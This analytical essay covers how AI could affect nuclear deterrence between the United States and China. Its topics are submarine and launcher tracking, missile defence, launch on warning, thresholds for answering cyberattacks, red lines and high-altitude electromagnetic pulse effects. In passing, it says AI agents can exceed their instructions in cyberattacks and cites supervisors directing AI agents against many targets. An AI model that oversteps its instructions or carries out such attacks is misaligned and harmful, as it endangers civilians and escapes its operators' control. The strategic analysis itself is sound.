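In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) offer a thought experiment about such acceleration. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, there would be a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first patrol. Pruet and colleagues do not predict such rapid progress, but they point out that navies have no experience of planning for it.

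### The case that enough weapons would survive

Submarines are hard to detect underwater. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies rely mainly on sound. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the water distorts it on the way. Submarines have also become quieter, and commercial shipping has made the sea noisier. Winter-Levy notes that nuclear submarines have collided underwater because neither detected the other.

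AI can combine faint readings from many underwater sensors, but the United States would first have to deploy them. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks that even watching the narrow passages Chinese submarines must use to reach the open ocean would take a very large number of sensors, along with better batteries and smaller electronics. Underwater drones also struggle to communicate without being detected. Chinese submarines can lower their risk of being found by staying near home, where China can protect them and interfere with American sensors.

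Concealment can fail for a time. During parts of the Cold War, the United States was very good at following Soviet missile submarines, and at times it trailed every one on patrol, according to the journal International Security. But it could never have destroyed the whole Soviet arsenal at once, because the Soviet Union had other weapons and eventually adapted.

A country can protect its mobile launchers with simple measures, such as hanging netting over roads, hiding trucks in tunnels, moving them under cloud cover or building decoys. Driving 50 per cent faster also more than doubles the area in which a truck might be. Suppose China has 50 launchers and 150 decoys, and an attacker's AI system for telling them apart rejects 90 per cent of the decoys but also 5 per cent of the real launchers. The attacker then has about 62 targets instead of 200, which saves many warheads, but it misses two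 or three real launchers on average. Adjusting the system to miss fewer launchers would make it accept more decoys.

The defender can also try to fool the system directly. Some AI researchers at the workshops behind Geist and Lohn's study thought that most machine learning was inherently vulnerable to manipulated images. China could also drive its launchers in misleading patterns for years so that American software learned the wrong habits. The United States would have no way to find out before a war whether its software had been fooled, since it can't rehearse an attack on every Chinese launcher and submarine.

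A surprise attack would avoid some of these obstacles. Pimpale's earlier essay *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* says that China and Russia keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, where they would be easy targets. But an attack is most likely during a crisis, when China would probably have dispersed its launchers. A president would also have to trust an untested system enough to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons.

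The sceptics have the better argument about the next few years. Pimpale's case depends on a country keeping a large AI lead while it builds enormous fleets of satellites, drones and interceptors, and China would see much of this construction and could respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that very fast AI progress could leave the defender temporarily behind. Software is the most worrying part because Beijing might not know if a new model suddenly made much better use of images that American satellites already collect.

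### Why doubt is enough

AI can put China's retaliation in doubt long before it makes an American attack sensible, because an American president would need near certainty of success to attempt a disarming strike, while a much smaller chance would be enough to alarm a Chinese leader. If both governments put the chance of success at 20 per cent, the president would consider a strike reckless, but the Chinese leader would still find the danger intolerable. Geist and Lohn suggest that a system that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that does.

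Chinese analysts already express this fear. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, reports that they expect American AI to help find China's land-based and submarine launchers, expose them to precise nuclear or conventional strikes, and improve American missile defences. The United States may come to share the fear because, according to a study Yuan cites, China has placed sensors in the oceans and in space with the aim of eventually tracking American submarines worldwide.

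Like an intrusion into a command system, such fears could prompt risky measures such as dispersing missiles or letting junior commanders launch them. They also give a government a reason to build more weapons. Horowitz concludes more broadly that the more confident a government is in its ability to retaliate, the less likely it is to take dangerous risks with AI in its own nuclear forces. By this reasoning, American efforts to track Chinese launchers could lead Beijing to automate systems that Washington would much prefer to remain under human control.

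### Golden Dome

Missile defence adds to China's doubt because it works best against a force already reduced by an attack. The United States has 44 long-range interceptors, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target, according to Pimpale's earlier essay. If it fires four at each incoming warhead, and their failures are independent, it stops about 96 per cent of the warheads it fires at but runs out of interceptors after 11 warheads. This is almost useless against a full Chinese attack, but by this calculation it would let through an average of 0.2 of the five survivors in the first row of the table. Decoys would make the defence much less effective in practice, but Chinese planners cannot count on that.

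Golden Dome is President Trump's plan for a much larger system, including interceptors in orbit. The United States had previously aimed to defend itself against small attacks, mainly from North Korea, and to rely on deterrence against Russia and China. Trump's order of January 2025 also called for defence against "peer" adversaries. This weakens Brad Roberts's reassurance that limited American defences could not threaten China's ability to retaliate.

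It is doubtful that the United States can build such a system. An intercontinental missile travels at about 20 times the speed of sound, arrives in under 30 minutes, and can release decoys that cost far less than interceptors. Interceptors in low orbit pass over any one country only briefly, so most would be in the wrong place when China launched. In an earlier essay, Pimpale imagines a constellation of about 100,000. Trump put the cost at $175 billion in May 2025. Winter-Levy mentioned a figure of around $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

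Attackers have usually had the advantage because adding a missile costs less than stopping one. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 and the attacker's costs did not change, the advantage would pass to the defender. The assumption that China's costs would stay the same is a big one, because China has its own AI industry that could help lower them.

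China may build more missiles whether or not Golden Dome works. If it wants five warheads to get through after a strike that destroys 95 per cent of its arsenal, it needs 100 warheads against no defence, 200 against one that stops half, and 500 against one that stops 80 per cent. A cautious planner would have to prepare for the better defence years before knowing whether the United States could build it. Washington might then take several hundred new warheads as evidence that China wanted superiority.

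### China's move towards launch on warning

An attacker can easily find missiles in silos, but a country can avoid losing them by launching before enemy warheads land. Russia has faced similar pressure to launch early. Geist and Lohn write that it once planned to rely on mobile missiles, came to doubt that they would survive, and returned to large silo-based missiles that it might have to launch during an attack.

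The Pentagon thinks China is developing a version of this, which it calls "early warning counterstrike". In its December 2025 report on the Chinese military, it said that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silos. It added that Chinese infrared satellites could reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Large ground radars would then confirm the attack as the warheads approached.

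If the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, China's leaders have about 26 minutes after the alert to confirm it, decide how to respond and launch their own missiles. A missile fired from a submarine gives them much less time. Pimpale estimates that one on a low trajectory could travel 2,000 km in ten minutes, which would leave them about six minutes.

Beijing could argue that launch on warning is consistent with its no-first-use pledge, since the enemy would already have fired. But if the alarm were false, China would have started a nuclear war while believing it was keeping its pledge. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system gave a false alarm of incoming American missiles, which the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported as a malfunction.

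AI might reduce false alarms, and Horowitz notes that faster detection could give leaders more time to think. But there are no real nuclear attacks to train a warning system on, so developers would have to use simulations. And if the system worked well for years, an officer in Petrov's position might be less willing to overrule it.

Reducing false alarms can also make leaders more likely to launch when an alarm sounds. Suppose that on each day of a crisis there is a one in 1,000 chance of a real attack, which the system always detects, and a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. An alarm is then about 50 per cent likely to be real. If AI cuts the daily chance of a false alarm to one in 10,000, an alarm is about 91 per cent likely to be real. The chance of a false alarm during a 30-day crisis falls from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent. But under the 60 per cent first-strike threshold used earlier,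 leaders would wait after an alarm from the old system and launch after one from the new system.

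## When a cyberattack would be answered with force

A missile alarm indicates what kind of attack leaders may be facing, but when a cyberattack shuts down a power grid, they must also decide whether it deserves a military response at all. A state's retaliation threshold is the level of harm at which it would answer an attack with military force, conventional or nuclear. People who disagree about where it lies often have different thresholds in mind. The legal threshold is the point at which the victim may use force, the political threshold is the point at which its leaders would feel they had to, and the nuclear threshold is the point at which they might use nuclear weapons. For example, a blackout caused by a Chinese cyberattack could give the United States a legal right to bomb a Chinese headquarters, but the president might still prefer sanctions.

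### The legal threshold

The United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against each other but preserves their right to defend themselves if an "armed attack" occurs. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice treated armed attacks as the gravest uses of force and distinguished them from lesser ones by their scale and effects. The court held, for example, that arming rebels in a neighbouring country may be a use of force but is not an armed attack.

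The *Tallinn Manual*, which a group of mostly Western legal scholars published in 2013 and expanded in 2017, applies the same test to cyberattacks. The weapon does not matter, so code that opens a dam's gates is equivalent to a bomb that breaks the dam if the flood is the same. The scholars agreed that a cyberattack could be an armed attack if it killed people or did serious physical damage, but they disagreed about one that ruined a stock exchange without physically damaging anything. A blackout is hard to classify under this test because the equipment may be intact, and people die only when things that need electricity stop working.

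The United States sets the legal threshold lower than the court did. Its lawyers hold that any illegal use of force gives the victim a right of self-defence. In a 2012 speech Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said a cyberattack would be a use of force if, for example, it caused a nuclear meltdown, opened a dam above a populated area or made aircraft crash. The response still has to be necessary and proportionate. The right also extends to defending allies, and in 2019 the United States and Japan declared that a cyberattack could in some circumstances trigger their defence treaty.

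China accepts that the UN Charter applies to cyberspace but has resisted working out when a cyberattack would justify force. In a 2021 position paper, its government urged states to be prudent about applying the law of war and self-defence there, to avoid turning cyberspace into a battlefield. This caution also suits Beijing, because a clear right of self-defence would most help the country that is best at tracing attacks and can strike back across an ocean. But it leaves American planners unsure how much damage to a Chinese power grid Beijing would regard as an armed attack.

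### What leaders feel bound to answer

Governments have rarely answered a cyberattack with military force, regardless of what the law allowed. In 2011 an American military official told the Wall Street Journal that if an enemy shut down the US power grid, the United States might put a missile down one of the enemy's smokestacks. But the United States has mostly responded to cyberattacks with indictments, sanctions and diplomacy. In May 2019 Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers, but the two sides were already exchanging fire.

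One explanation is that people care about the type of weapon as well as the damage. Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested this in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019). In strategy, a firebreak is a distinction between weapons that stops a conflict from escalating, named after the strip of cleared land that stops a forest fire from spreading.

Kreps and Schneider recruited almost 1,100 Americans online and had each of them read about an attack on American infrastructure. *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider 2018) describes nine versions of an attack on a power plant, which varied by means (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and result (economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout). When the attack killed thousands, 42 per cent of participants supported responding with air strikes if it was a cyberattack, 55 per cent if it was conventional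 and 62 per cent if it was nuclear, according to the researchers' summary for Good Authority, a political science site.

If the participants were spread evenly, only about 120 people read each version. The 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks is then about twice its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Support for bombing another country is still substantial at 42 per cent, so a president who wanted to strike would not face near-unanimous public opposition.

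Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may find it hard to imagine a cyberattack killing thousands, or may be less frightened by deaths that come days later and without explosions. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later study of public support for retaliation, describes the cause as still unclear. The explanation matters because a firebreak that depends on nobody having seen a highly lethal cyberattack might not survive the first one.

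*Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (Shandler, Gross and colleagues, 2021) tested a smaller attack with more realistic materials. Its 1,848 participants were in the United States, Britain and Israel. Some saw no report, while the rest watched professionally made television reports about terrorism on a railway. The attackers either derailed a train, killing seven passengers, or stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. The attack was either cyber or conventional in each version. All participants then rated their support for cyber and missile strikes on a scale from 1 to 6.

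| Attack in the news report | Support, three countries | Support, United States only |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, seven killed | 3.42 | 3.21 |
| Cyber, seven killed | 3.26 | 3.24 |
| Conventional, money stolen | 3.23 | 3.07 |
| Cyber, money stolen | 3.02 | 2.95 |

Shandler and colleagues conclude that the firebreak disappears once a cyberattack kills people, because the gap between the two lethal attacks was not statistically significant. The averages support a weaker conclusion. Deaths raised support for retaliation but did little to narrow the gap between weapons, which was 0.21 points when nobody died and 0.16 when people did. Among the Americans alone, no attack produced clearly more support for retaliation than any other.

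Inkstick's *Ladder Theory Part II* describes a third experiment, in which support for harsher retaliation rose steadily with the severity of the attack, with "no bright line." Together, the studies suggest that people support retaliation somewhat less after a cyberattack than after a bombing, but that the difference is too small to rely on when many people have died.

Kreps and Schneider note that experienced American officials in wargames were also more likely to ignore cyberattacks than to answer them with military force. In *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) use simulations and surveys and reach the same conclusion as the Lonergans, that cyber operations can help calm a crisis. However, none of these survey experiments included Chinese participants, and the railway study asked about terrorists, whom a country can strike without risking nuclear war.

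### American policy on nuclear retaliation

American policy leaves the president free to answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Since 2010 the United States has said it would consider using them only in "extreme circumstances". In its *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2018), the first Trump administration added that these could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Its examples were attacks on American or allied civilians and infrastructure, and attacks on nuclear forces or the systems used to command them and warn of attack. NTI, a nuclear security organisation, points out that this addition, only two sentences long, greatly widened what could count as extreme.

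When the Pentagon presented the 2018 review, its policy chief, John Rood, would not say whether a massive cyberattack could qualify as an extreme attack that might draw a nuclear response, according to *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018). The deputy defence secretary, Patrick Shanahan, called the review's new wording "stabilizing" and said it would make nuclear use by anyone less likely.

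Under the Biden administration, the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) removed the earlier examples of strategic attacks but said that nuclear weapons might still help deter a "narrow range" of non-nuclear attacks with strategic effects. It said the bar for using nuclear weapons was very high. The administration considered promising never to use them first, and also considered declaring that their "sole purpose" was to deter or answer nuclear attacks. It rejected both because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do strategic damage, though it kept sole purpose as a long-term goal. A Pentagon official explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Officials Explain Biden's Shift on Nuclear Policy* that the review deliberately did not define a strategic attack or give examples.

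The second Trump administration has not published a nuclear posture review. *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the under secretary responsible for Pentagon policy, told senators in March 2026 that he did not plan a formal review and that the declaratory policy of Trump's first term was "very good". This suggests that the 2018 wording, which mentions infrastructure and command systems, is again the best guide to US policy.

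Colby did, however, start a narrower review of the guidance for using nuclear weapons. On 5 August 2026 he told a conference in Omaha that it would look for "rationally employable, limited options" (Liang, 2026, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*). This probably means more tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and smaller yields. Colby argued that a president with only enormous options would probably refuse to use any of them. He also said of the United States and China that "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate", which comes close to the admission of mutual vulnerability that Washington has long avoided.

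Colby announced no change to declaratory policy and said the review would stay secret, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, told reporters the same day that a wider range of weapons in a region would make an adversary less willing to use nuclear weapons there. Neither man made clear whether the new weapons would be used to start a nuclear exchange or only to respond to one. In September testimony published in Klippenstein's *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (2026), Colby described the purpose as deterring or responding to "a nuclear contingency", which suggests they are for responding. But before he took office, he had recommended planning for limited nuclear strikes on targets that China values, according to the Arms Control Association (2026).

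Low-yield nuclear weapons could make an American threat of nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack more credible. Threatening to use one low-yield warhead against a military base in response to a blackout is somewhat more credible than threatening to destroy cities, which is hardly credible. If Chinese leaders believe the threat, they may be more careful about attacking the American grid. They may also think that the United States is more willing to use nuclear weapons in general, which would raise p, their estimate of the chance of an American first strike. Correll's argument covers only the effect on Chinese caution about attacking the grid.

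### The edges of no first use

China's no-first-use pledge, read literally, rules out a nuclear response to any cyberattack. The dispute is over whether Beijing would keep the pledge if a conventional or cyber attack were disabling its nuclear forces or their command system.

Some Chinese specialists have openly doubted China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. Shen Dingli of Fudan University argued in 2005 that it was inconceivable that China would let precision conventional weapons destroy its nuclear arsenal without using it. A 2004 textbook for China's missile force discussed lowering the threshold for nuclear deterrence if a stronger enemy threatened conventional attacks on nuclear facilities, large dams or major cities. Several American analysts took this as a plan to abandon the pledge. Others think it describes ways of signalling, such as visibly raising the alert level, which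 would not break a pledge about use.

The Pentagon has taken the more worried view. In its 2023 report on the Chinese military, it judged that China would probably consider a nuclear strike if a non-nuclear attack threatened the viability of its nuclear forces or command system, or had effects close to those of a nuclear strike. This is much like the American policy of 2018. In its 2022 review, the Pentagon had also said that a larger arsenal could allow China to adopt "limited nuclear first use", but this is poor evidence of China's intentions because it concerns only what China will be able to do.

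Cunningham and Fravel's evidence about China's plans and weapons supports the credibility of its pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, but China has never had to keep that pledge during a cyberattack that was cutting its leaders off from their missiles. Keeping it then could mean losing the ability to retaliate.

Beijing benefits from the uncertainty. If it announced an exception for attacks on its command system, it would lose the diplomatic credit it gets from an unconditional pledge. If it convinced Washington that there was no exception, American commanders might feel freer to attack that system. An unconditional pledge that foreigners do not fully believe avoids both problems, but it also gives American planners a reason to prepare for Chinese first use.

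### Vague or precise thresholds

American officials argue that a vague threshold makes an attacker cautious. The Pentagon said in its fact sheet *Nuclear Strategy and Policy* (2022) that its approach "complicates adversary decision making". To illustrate, suppose an attacker gains one point for each unit of damage it does and loses 100 points if the defender retaliates. If the defender announces that it will retaliate at 50 units, the attacker does 49.

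Now suppose the attacker knows only that the threshold is somewhere between 20 and 80, with every point equally likely. Each unit of damage beyond 20 still gains it one point, but also adds a 1-in-60 chance of losing 100, an expected loss of about 1.7. The attacker therefore stops at 20, and the defender suffers 29 fewer units of damage because the threshold is vague.

This depends on the attacker judging the range correctly. An optimistic attacker that believes the threshold lies between 50 and 80 will do 50 units of damage. If the true range is 20 to 80, it has a 50 per cent chance of provoking retaliation that it considered impossible. The wargame run by Schneider and colleagues gives some reason to expect such optimism, because players trusted their own cyber weapon and played down the enemy's. A government that has done 30 units of damage several times without a response may be especially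 prone to such optimism.

A precise threshold reduces this kind of misjudgment. It also helps commanders check their own plans, and it may matter more as they delegate work to AI agents. An officer can order an agent to stay out of nuclear warning systems, but it is hard to see how an agent would apply an order to avoid anything "significant". However, a defender that sets the threshold at 50 units of damage more or less permits 49. Once an attack reaches 50, the defender must retaliate or lose credibility, even if the attack turns out to be a mistake.

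A precise line also depends on attackers being able to control how much damage they do. Malware spreads, grids fail in ways engineers do not expect, and AI agents can exceed their instructions, so an attacker that aims to stay just below the line may cross it. A cautious attacker would leave a margin, but if the effects are hard to predict, the margin has to be wide, which reduces the advantage of a precise line over a vague one.

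Kreps and Schneider's separate objection to the vague nuclear threat is that the public would think nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack excessive, and adversaries would know it. The model suggests a partial answer. If nuclear retaliation would lose the attacker 10,000 points, a 1 per cent chance of it is as bad as a certain loss of 100, so the threat can deter even an attacker who thinks it will very probably not be carried out. But it may also frighten the attacker into putting its own nuclear forces on alert, which an equally effective conventional threat might not do.

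In a 2018 presentation, Schneider suggests narrowing what deterrence covers and making the threatened punishments more believable, by concentrating on states, protecting specific targets and perhaps staying ambiguous about effects. For the United States and China, this could mean declaring nuclear command and warning systems off limits while saying little about how either would respond to an attack on them. The governments could name the category without listing the networks, since a list would show the other side's hackers where to look. But those networks also serve conventional forces, so hackers who meant to obey the rule might still break into one.

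### One blackout in three versions

Suppose a cyberattack shuts down part of the American power grid during a crisis over Taiwan, before any shooting starts. Assume also that investigators are certain China's leaders ordered it, though in a real crisis they might not be. The table shows how the response changes with the amount of damage.

| | Six hours, no deaths | Five days, 40 deaths | The same, and a missile base loses power |
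|---|---|---|---|
| **Legal** | Probably not an armed attack | Probably an armed attack | Probably an armed attack |
| **Political** | Sanctions or a cyberattack in return | Strong pressure for military action | Stronger pressure, and much less time |
| **Nuclear** | Far below the threshold | Possibly within the 2018 wording, but a nuclear response is very unlikely | Clearly among the 2018 examples, but a nuclear response is still unlikely |

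The six-hour blackout resembles the one in Ukraine in 2015, which other governments did not treat as an armed attack. Causing such a blackout is probably still illegal, as interference in another state's affairs. The United States could respond with countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that the law permits to make an offender stop. It could, for example, launch a cyberattack on the responsible Chinese unit, but countermeasures must not involve force.

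Five days without power would kill people indirectly, because home oxygen machines would stop and generator fumes would poison families. The scale-and-effects test generally counts consequences the attacker could foresee, and most lawyers would probably consider 40 such deaths enough for the United States to use force legally. A strike on the hackers' headquarters might be a proportionate response, but a general war certainly would not be.

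The president might not know that 40 people had died. When a winter storm cut off power to millions of Texans in February 2021, the state counted 57 deaths a month later, but its final count at the end of the year was 246. During a crisis over a cyberattack, officials would have early reports and estimates, and their judgment of whether the attack had crossed the legal line could depend on which estimate they believed.

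Public reaction is also hard to predict. Kreps and Schneider found 42 per cent support for air strikes after a cyberattack that killed thousands, so support might be lower after 40 deaths. The railway experiment suggests otherwise, since seven deaths brought support close to the level for a conventional attack. Both studies described a single shocking event. Deaths that emerge one by one over months might cause less anger, and Shandler and colleagues found that anger was what made people want to retaliate.

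In the third version, the same blackout cuts the outside power to a base such as F.E. Warren in Wyoming. The U.S. Department of Defense said in 2018 that the base was responsible for 150 intercontinental missiles in three states. The missile sites have generators and batteries, so they would keep working at first, and American submarines at sea would be unaffected. If nothing else had happened, the president could safely wait.

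The loss of power would still make an attack on civilians begin to look to officials like an attack on the nuclear force, perhaps the first part of a larger one. Acton (2020) warns in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* that even unfounded fears of this kind can create pressure to use weapons before losing them. If a warning satellite failed the same afternoon, for whatever reason, waiting would seem far riskier to those officials.

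The third version would be more dangerous if the United States had attacked a Chinese grid. China would have to bring most of its warheads out of storage during the crisis, and a blackout at a base could interfere with that. The same law would apply. China's no-first-use pledge would forbid a nuclear response, but Beijing might consider one, according to the Pentagon's 2023 assessment.

### Many small attacks

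An attacker can do as much damage as the five-day blackout by causing many small ones. If one in five six-hour blackouts caused an accident that killed one person, 200 of them would kill about 40 people. If one supervisor can direct AI agents against 24 targets in a shift, as estimated earlier from the Anthropic case, 200 attempts would take nine shifts. Causing 200 blackouts would take more shifts if many attempts failed.

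Small attacks on infrastructure already come in clusters. *Changing China's Cyber Calculus* (Ferren, 2026) describes a campaign by Iran-backed hackers. In July 2026 at least 12 American states reported attacks on water and sewage controllers, and some operators lost pressure. In August the Telegraph reported that Iranian hackers had shut down a British power plant for four days, and American officials warned that attackers were using an AI-generated script against industrial controllers. Any one of these incidents would be a weak case for military action, but together they begin to look like a campaign against civilian life.

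Lawyers disagree about whether a victim may count such incidents together as an armed attack. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the United States argued before the International Court of Justice that a series of Iranian attacks on shipping had justified its use of force. The court found that the incidents did not amount to an armed attack even cumulatively, which left open the possibility that a worse series might. NATO declared in 2021 that the cumulative effect of malicious cyber activities might in some circumstances count as an armed attack. The *Tallinn Manual* allows a victim to combine attacks if they are related and come from the same attacker, or from several acting together.

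That condition is hard to meet. If investigators can connect only half of the 200 blackouts to China, they can attribute only 20 deaths to it. Criminals or Iranian hackers may have caused the other blackouts, and counting those deaths against China would then punish it for attacks it did not carry out. Investigators also spend less effort on each small attack than on a large one, so the total is likely to be uncertain when a president wants to know it.

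A long campaign is also likely to cross the threshold for a forceful response by accident. Suppose each attack has a 1 per cent chance of doing something its planners did not intend, such as killing patients in a hospital or cutting power to a missile base. The chance that at least one of 200 attacks does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. A commander who judges each attack separately could approve all 200 as 99 per cent safe, even though at least one will probably have unintended effects. AI raises this risk by increasing the number of attacks, unless it also makes each one much more reliable.

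Governments may get used to small attacks. Healey and Jervis (2020) describe two decades of increasing aggression in cyberspace as "a ratchet, not a pendulum", because states come to expect each new kind of attack and the level of aggression does not go back down. This evidence suggests that the political threshold for responding with force has risen along with the attacks. The result looks stable, but attackers learn from it that the next step will also be safe.

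Physical attacks show how such tolerance can end. Between October 2023 and January 2024, militias backed by Iran attacked American forces in the Middle East more than 150 times. Washington answered some attacks with limited air strikes. Then a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, and within a week the United States had struck more than 85 targets. The militias had used similar weapons for months, and this attack differed from many of the others mainly because it reached its target. A Chinese commander causing a series of small blackouts might likewise see the one that provokes an American strike as routine.

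## Red lines and a nuclear detonation above a country

The United States has deliberately been vague about how much it would tolerate, so a Chinese commander running a campaign of small blackouts could not know where the limit was. The alternative is a red line, a declared limit with a stated or implied penalty for crossing it. A red line works when both sides can recognise the forbidden act, a breach is visible, the penalty is believable, and a state that holds back can expect to avoid it.

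President Obama's warning to Syria in August 2012 left unclear what act would cross his red line. He said that seeing "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons moving or in use would change his thinking, but did not say how many that meant. Small chemical attacks followed, and a year later a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Obama prepared air strikes, asked Congress to approve them, and then accepted a Russian proposal for Syria to give up its chemical weapons instead.

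China drew a much clearer line in October 1950, when Premier Zhou Enlai told the Indian ambassador in Beijing that China would enter the Korean War if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. The United States had no embassy in Beijing, and American officials distrusted the ambassador and thought Zhou was bluffing. American troops crossed the parallel and were fighting Chinese troops within weeks.

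The need for assurance is easier to overlook. Schelling pointed out in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat to shoot a man if he takes another step works only if he thinks he will be safe standing still. Suppose a state gains g by crossing a line and loses L if it suffers the penalty. It puts the chance of the penalty at q if it crosses and at r if it does not. It holds back when

g < (q − r) × L

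Suppose a state would gain 45 by crossing a red line (g) and lose 100 if punished (L). If it expects a 60 per cent chance of punishment if it crosses (q) and a 10 per cent chance if it does not (r), crossing raises its expected penalty by (q − r)L, or 50, so it holds back. If it comes to believe that r is 30 per cent, the increase falls to 30 and it crosses. Making restraint safer therefore deters as much as making the threat equally more believable. Poor attribution weakens deterrence in both ways, because it makes a guilty state less likely to be punished and an innocent state more likely to be.

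Nuclear explosions generally seem well suited to a red line because satellites would detect them at once and nobody would blame a criminal gang, but a warhead detonated high above a country is a difficult case. The explosion might kill nobody directly, its effects could cover several countries, and the government that fired the warhead might deny that it had started a nuclear war.

### How the pulse forms

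A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) is the burst of electromagnetic energy that a nuclear explosion above about 30 km sends over a wide area of ground. The explosion releases gamma rays, which dense air near the ground would absorb within a short distance but which travel far in the thin air at high altitude. Those heading downwards reach thicker air roughly 30 km up and knock electrons out of its molecules. The earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them give off radio waves. So many electrons do this at almost the same moment that the waves add up to one very strong pulse.

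A bigger bomb does not produce a proportionately bigger pulse, because the electrons knock other electrons loose, which makes the air conduct electricity and partly short-circuits the pulse. Michael Bernardin, a weapons designer at Los Alamos, told a House Committee on Armed Services hearing, *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to U.S. Military and Civilian Infrastructure* (1999), that this effect typically limits the field to 30,000 volts per metre. In a hydrogen bomb, the small explosion that sets off the large one can also weaken the large one's pulse by ionising the air first.

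Engineers divide the pulse into three parts. Horton (2019), in *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview*, gives the strength of each.

- E1, the fast part, reaches 50,000 volts per metre at the worst spot on the ground and rises in 2.5 billionths of a second, too quickly for ordinary lightning protection. It threatens electronics. Even a 1 cm wire could pick up 500 volts.
- E2, the middle part, reaches about 100 volts per metre and resembles the effect of a nearby lightning strike. Horton expects it to do no harm to high-voltage power lines.
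- E3, the slow part, reaches only tens of volts per kilometre and resembles a severe solar storm. It matters because power lines are so long. At 35 volts per kilometre, a 200 km line would have 7,000 volts across it, enough to drive currents that transformers are not built to carry.

The height of the burst determines how much ground the fast pulse can reach. The pulse travels in straight lines, so it stops at the horizon as seen from the explosion, which is about √(2Rh) away, where h is the height of the burst and R is the earth's radius, 6,371 km. Quadrupling the height doubles the distance. The strongest fields come from bursts at about 75 km, according to *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions*, a paper by US Army officers Scott Pence and Adam Reynolds for CSIS, a Washington research organisation.

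| Height of burst | Distance to horizon | Fast pulse on the ground | Satellites in low orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km | 620 km | Appreciable, but below its maximum | Little effect |
| 75 km | 980 km | Near its maximum | Some at risk |
| 200 km | 1,600 km | Peaks of 12,000 to 25,000 volts per metre in Bernardin's example | More at risk |
| 400 km | 2,260 km | Weaker, over a very large area | Severe damage |

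Radiation, rather than the pulse itself, damages satellites. A burst in space can directly irradiate up to a fifth of the satellites in low orbit. Electrons from the explosion also stay trapped in the earth's magnetic field, sometimes for years, and wear out any satellites that pass through them. CSIS gives the example of a replacement satellite designed to last two years that fails after a couple of months. Researchers at a Chinese military institute have studied how such a burst would affect Starlink, the American satellite network that Ukraine's army uses.

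### Starfish Prime and the argument over damage

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead about 400 km above Johnston Island in the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. Its electromagnetic pulse destroyed a commercial telecommunications system in Hawaii, some 1,400 km away, according to Government Executive's *Commission finds U.S. vulnerable to electromagnetic pulse attack* (2008). In the House Committee on Small Business hearing record *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (1999), Lowell Wood, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, said the pulse also shut down radio stations and street lights and stopped cars. Later accounts put the number of failed street lights on Oahu at about 300, and most of the island's lights stayed on. Telstar 1, a communications satellite launched the next day, failed within months.

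The 1962 test near Hawaii is a poor guide to an attack today. Electronics were much tougher then because few devices had microchips, so the same explosion would probably do more damage in Hawaii now. The explosion was also over the ocean, with few long power lines in range. The Soviet Union tested over land, in Kazakhstan, that October, and the pulse reportedly disabled a telephone line more than 500 km long and started a fire at a power station.

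The most alarming estimates come from a commission that Congress set up in 2001 to study the threat of electromagnetic pulse (EMP) attacks. The EMP Commission's *Assessing the Threat from EMP* (2017) calls a combined cyber and pulse attack an "existential threat" to American infrastructure. Peter Pry, who had worked for the commission, said in *Testimony before the Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Infrastructure Protection and Security Technologies* (2014) that an attack could cause a blackout lasting months or years and kill nine out of ten Americans through starvation, disease and social collapse.

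The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose members supply 90 per cent of American electricity, reached a much milder conclusion after three years of laboratory tests and modelling. EPRI (2019) found that a burst could black out a region but not the whole country, and would do minimal damage to large transformers, the hardest parts to replace. Recovery would take about as long as after other large blackouts, provided power companies had protected their equipment against the fast pulse.

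Because of that proviso, the forecast of a normal recovery describes a better-protected grid than the one the institute was studying. The study also covered only the high-voltage lines that carry power between regions. Its engineers had not yet examined power stations or local networks, and Horton warned readers in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* not to conclude that the institute had solved the problem. EPRI's preliminary work has since found that the fast pulse could do wide-scale damage to local networks.

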